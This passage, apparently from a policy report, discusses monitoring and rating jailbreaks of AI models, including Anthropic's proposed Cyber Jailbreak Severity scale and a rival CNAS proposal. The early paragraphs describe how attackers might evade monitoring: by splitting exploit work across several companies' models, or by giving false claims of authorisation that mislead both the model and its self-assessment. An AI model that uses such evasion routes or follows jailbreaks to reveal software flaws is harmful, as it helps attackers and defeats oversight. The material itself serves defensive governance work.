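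On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had judged potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. Anthropic has used the method since June, and it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed.

Self-assessment could be especially useful for repairs, because a model that has just found and fixed a serious flaw has a better chance than a small classifier of recognising what the repair revealed. Zhang and colleagues also expect assessments to improve as models do. However, the 78% measures agreement with another classifier, so a repair that revealed a flaw wouldn't lower the score if both missed it. A false claim of authorisation that led the model to help might also lead it to rate the conversation as harmless. And since the assessment comes after the answer, it can help stop a campaign but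 can't prevent the first repair.

An attacker could use one company's model to find a flaw and another's, or an open model on their own computer, to write the exploit, so no company would have records of all the work. Linder and colleagues doubt that even monitoring across requests would detect every attack split into parts.

### Rating a bypass after someone finds it

The dispute over Fable 5 was hard to resolve partly because the government and Anthropic had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak was. When Anthropic brought the model back, it proposed a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Amazon, Microsoft and Google are among the companies working on it (Quartz, 2026). The scale is meant to be exponential, with each level several times more serious than the one below.

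Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. Unreliable answers lower this score if an expert has to pick out the good ones.
- Breadth is how many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill with language models it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
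- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. One that is already public gets the full score.

The total gives a provisional level, which assessors can raise but not lower. They might raise it if the jailbreak produced a previously unknown critical flaw in widely used software, or if the developer could not fix the problem soon. If the capability gain is 0, scoring stops there and the finding is rated CJS-0. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives an example from each end of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4, and a harmless demonstration of a database attack, taken from common tutorials, is CJS-0.

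Anthropic illustrates the importance of timing with Log4Shell, a severe flaw, made public in December 2021, in widely used logging software. In three hypothetical cases, a jailbroken model finds the flaw, behaving in essentially the same way each time. In two of them, it does so in December 2021, when no other tool can, and the capability gain and severity are both high. In the third, a present-day model finds the flaw, but every security scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is 0 and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

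The scale suits a jailbreak whose value to an attacker is known, but it can underrate one that testers have tried only on easy flaws. Amazon reported flaws that Fable 5 had found, and Anthropic found that weaker models could find them too. If that means a capability gain of 0, the bypass is CJS-0, no matter how easy it is to use or how many programs it works on. If the same request also revealed a flaw that no other model could find, the capability gain would be much higher, and ease and breadth would count too. The rating could therefore rise several levels because a tester chose a different program.

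Moussouris argued that developers couldn't stop models from revealing flaws through repairs without making the models worse at defence. If she was right, the rule about problems that take a long time to fix would also give assessors a reason to raise the level here. But under the draft, scoring ends when the capability gain is 0, and it is unclear which rule would apply.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the scale with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws. CVSS gave those teams a common language, but many used its scores to decide what to fix first without considering whether attackers were exploiting a flaw or could reach the affected system. The US government's cybersecurity agency has since replaced CVSS-based repair rules with a broader decision process.

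The article warns that a jailbreak scale could have the same weakness. A jailbreak of a customer-service chatbot is much less dangerous than the same jailbreak of an agent that can change a company's live systems, but none of the four axes directly covers what the model can access. Access matters for repairs too, because an agent that can install a corrected program may also be able to install a harmful one.

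Resilient Cyber also objects to developers owning the scale that rates their own models. It would prefer an independent body such as OWASP, a software security non-profit that is developing a broader scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The article's author acknowledges that he is a founding member of that project, and Anthropic is also represented among the founding members. The objection is still reasonable, since a low rating can keep a company's product on the market.

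The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed an alternative a few days before Anthropic announced its scale. Its *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) recommends that the government do the assessment, using four axes that partly overlap with Anthropic's.

| What assessors want to know | Anthropic's draft | CNAS proposal |
|---|---|---|
| What the jailbreak gives an attacker | Capability gain | Unlocks |
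| How widely it works | Breadth | Universality |
| How much effort an attack takes | Ease of weaponisation | No separate axis |
| How easily others can obtain or reproduce it | Discoverability | Diffusion |
| Whether it works in long conversations and agent tasks | No separate axis | Depth |

Depth would help in judging a repair request, because a technique that reveals one flaw in a single answer is less serious than one that keeps working while an agent searches thousands of programs. Anthropic's breadth axis captures some of this difference, but a technique could work on many kinds of flaw in single answers and still fail in a long task.

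CNAS's main proposal is a permanent process run by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency. They would receive reports of new jailbreaks, reproduce each attack and its variants, test it on models from across the industry, and decide when it was safe to publish the details. They would also meet developers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders were ahead. CNAS doesn't define numerical levels, but the response would depend on the risk, from having the developer fix the jailbreak to requiring verified identities or withdrawing public access. The government could also help likely targets improve their security, which would reduce the harm even if the jailbreak still worked.

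Testing variants that included harder flaws and other kinds of task could have shown whether the technique in Amazon's report also worked on those. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic still described its own scale as an early draft.
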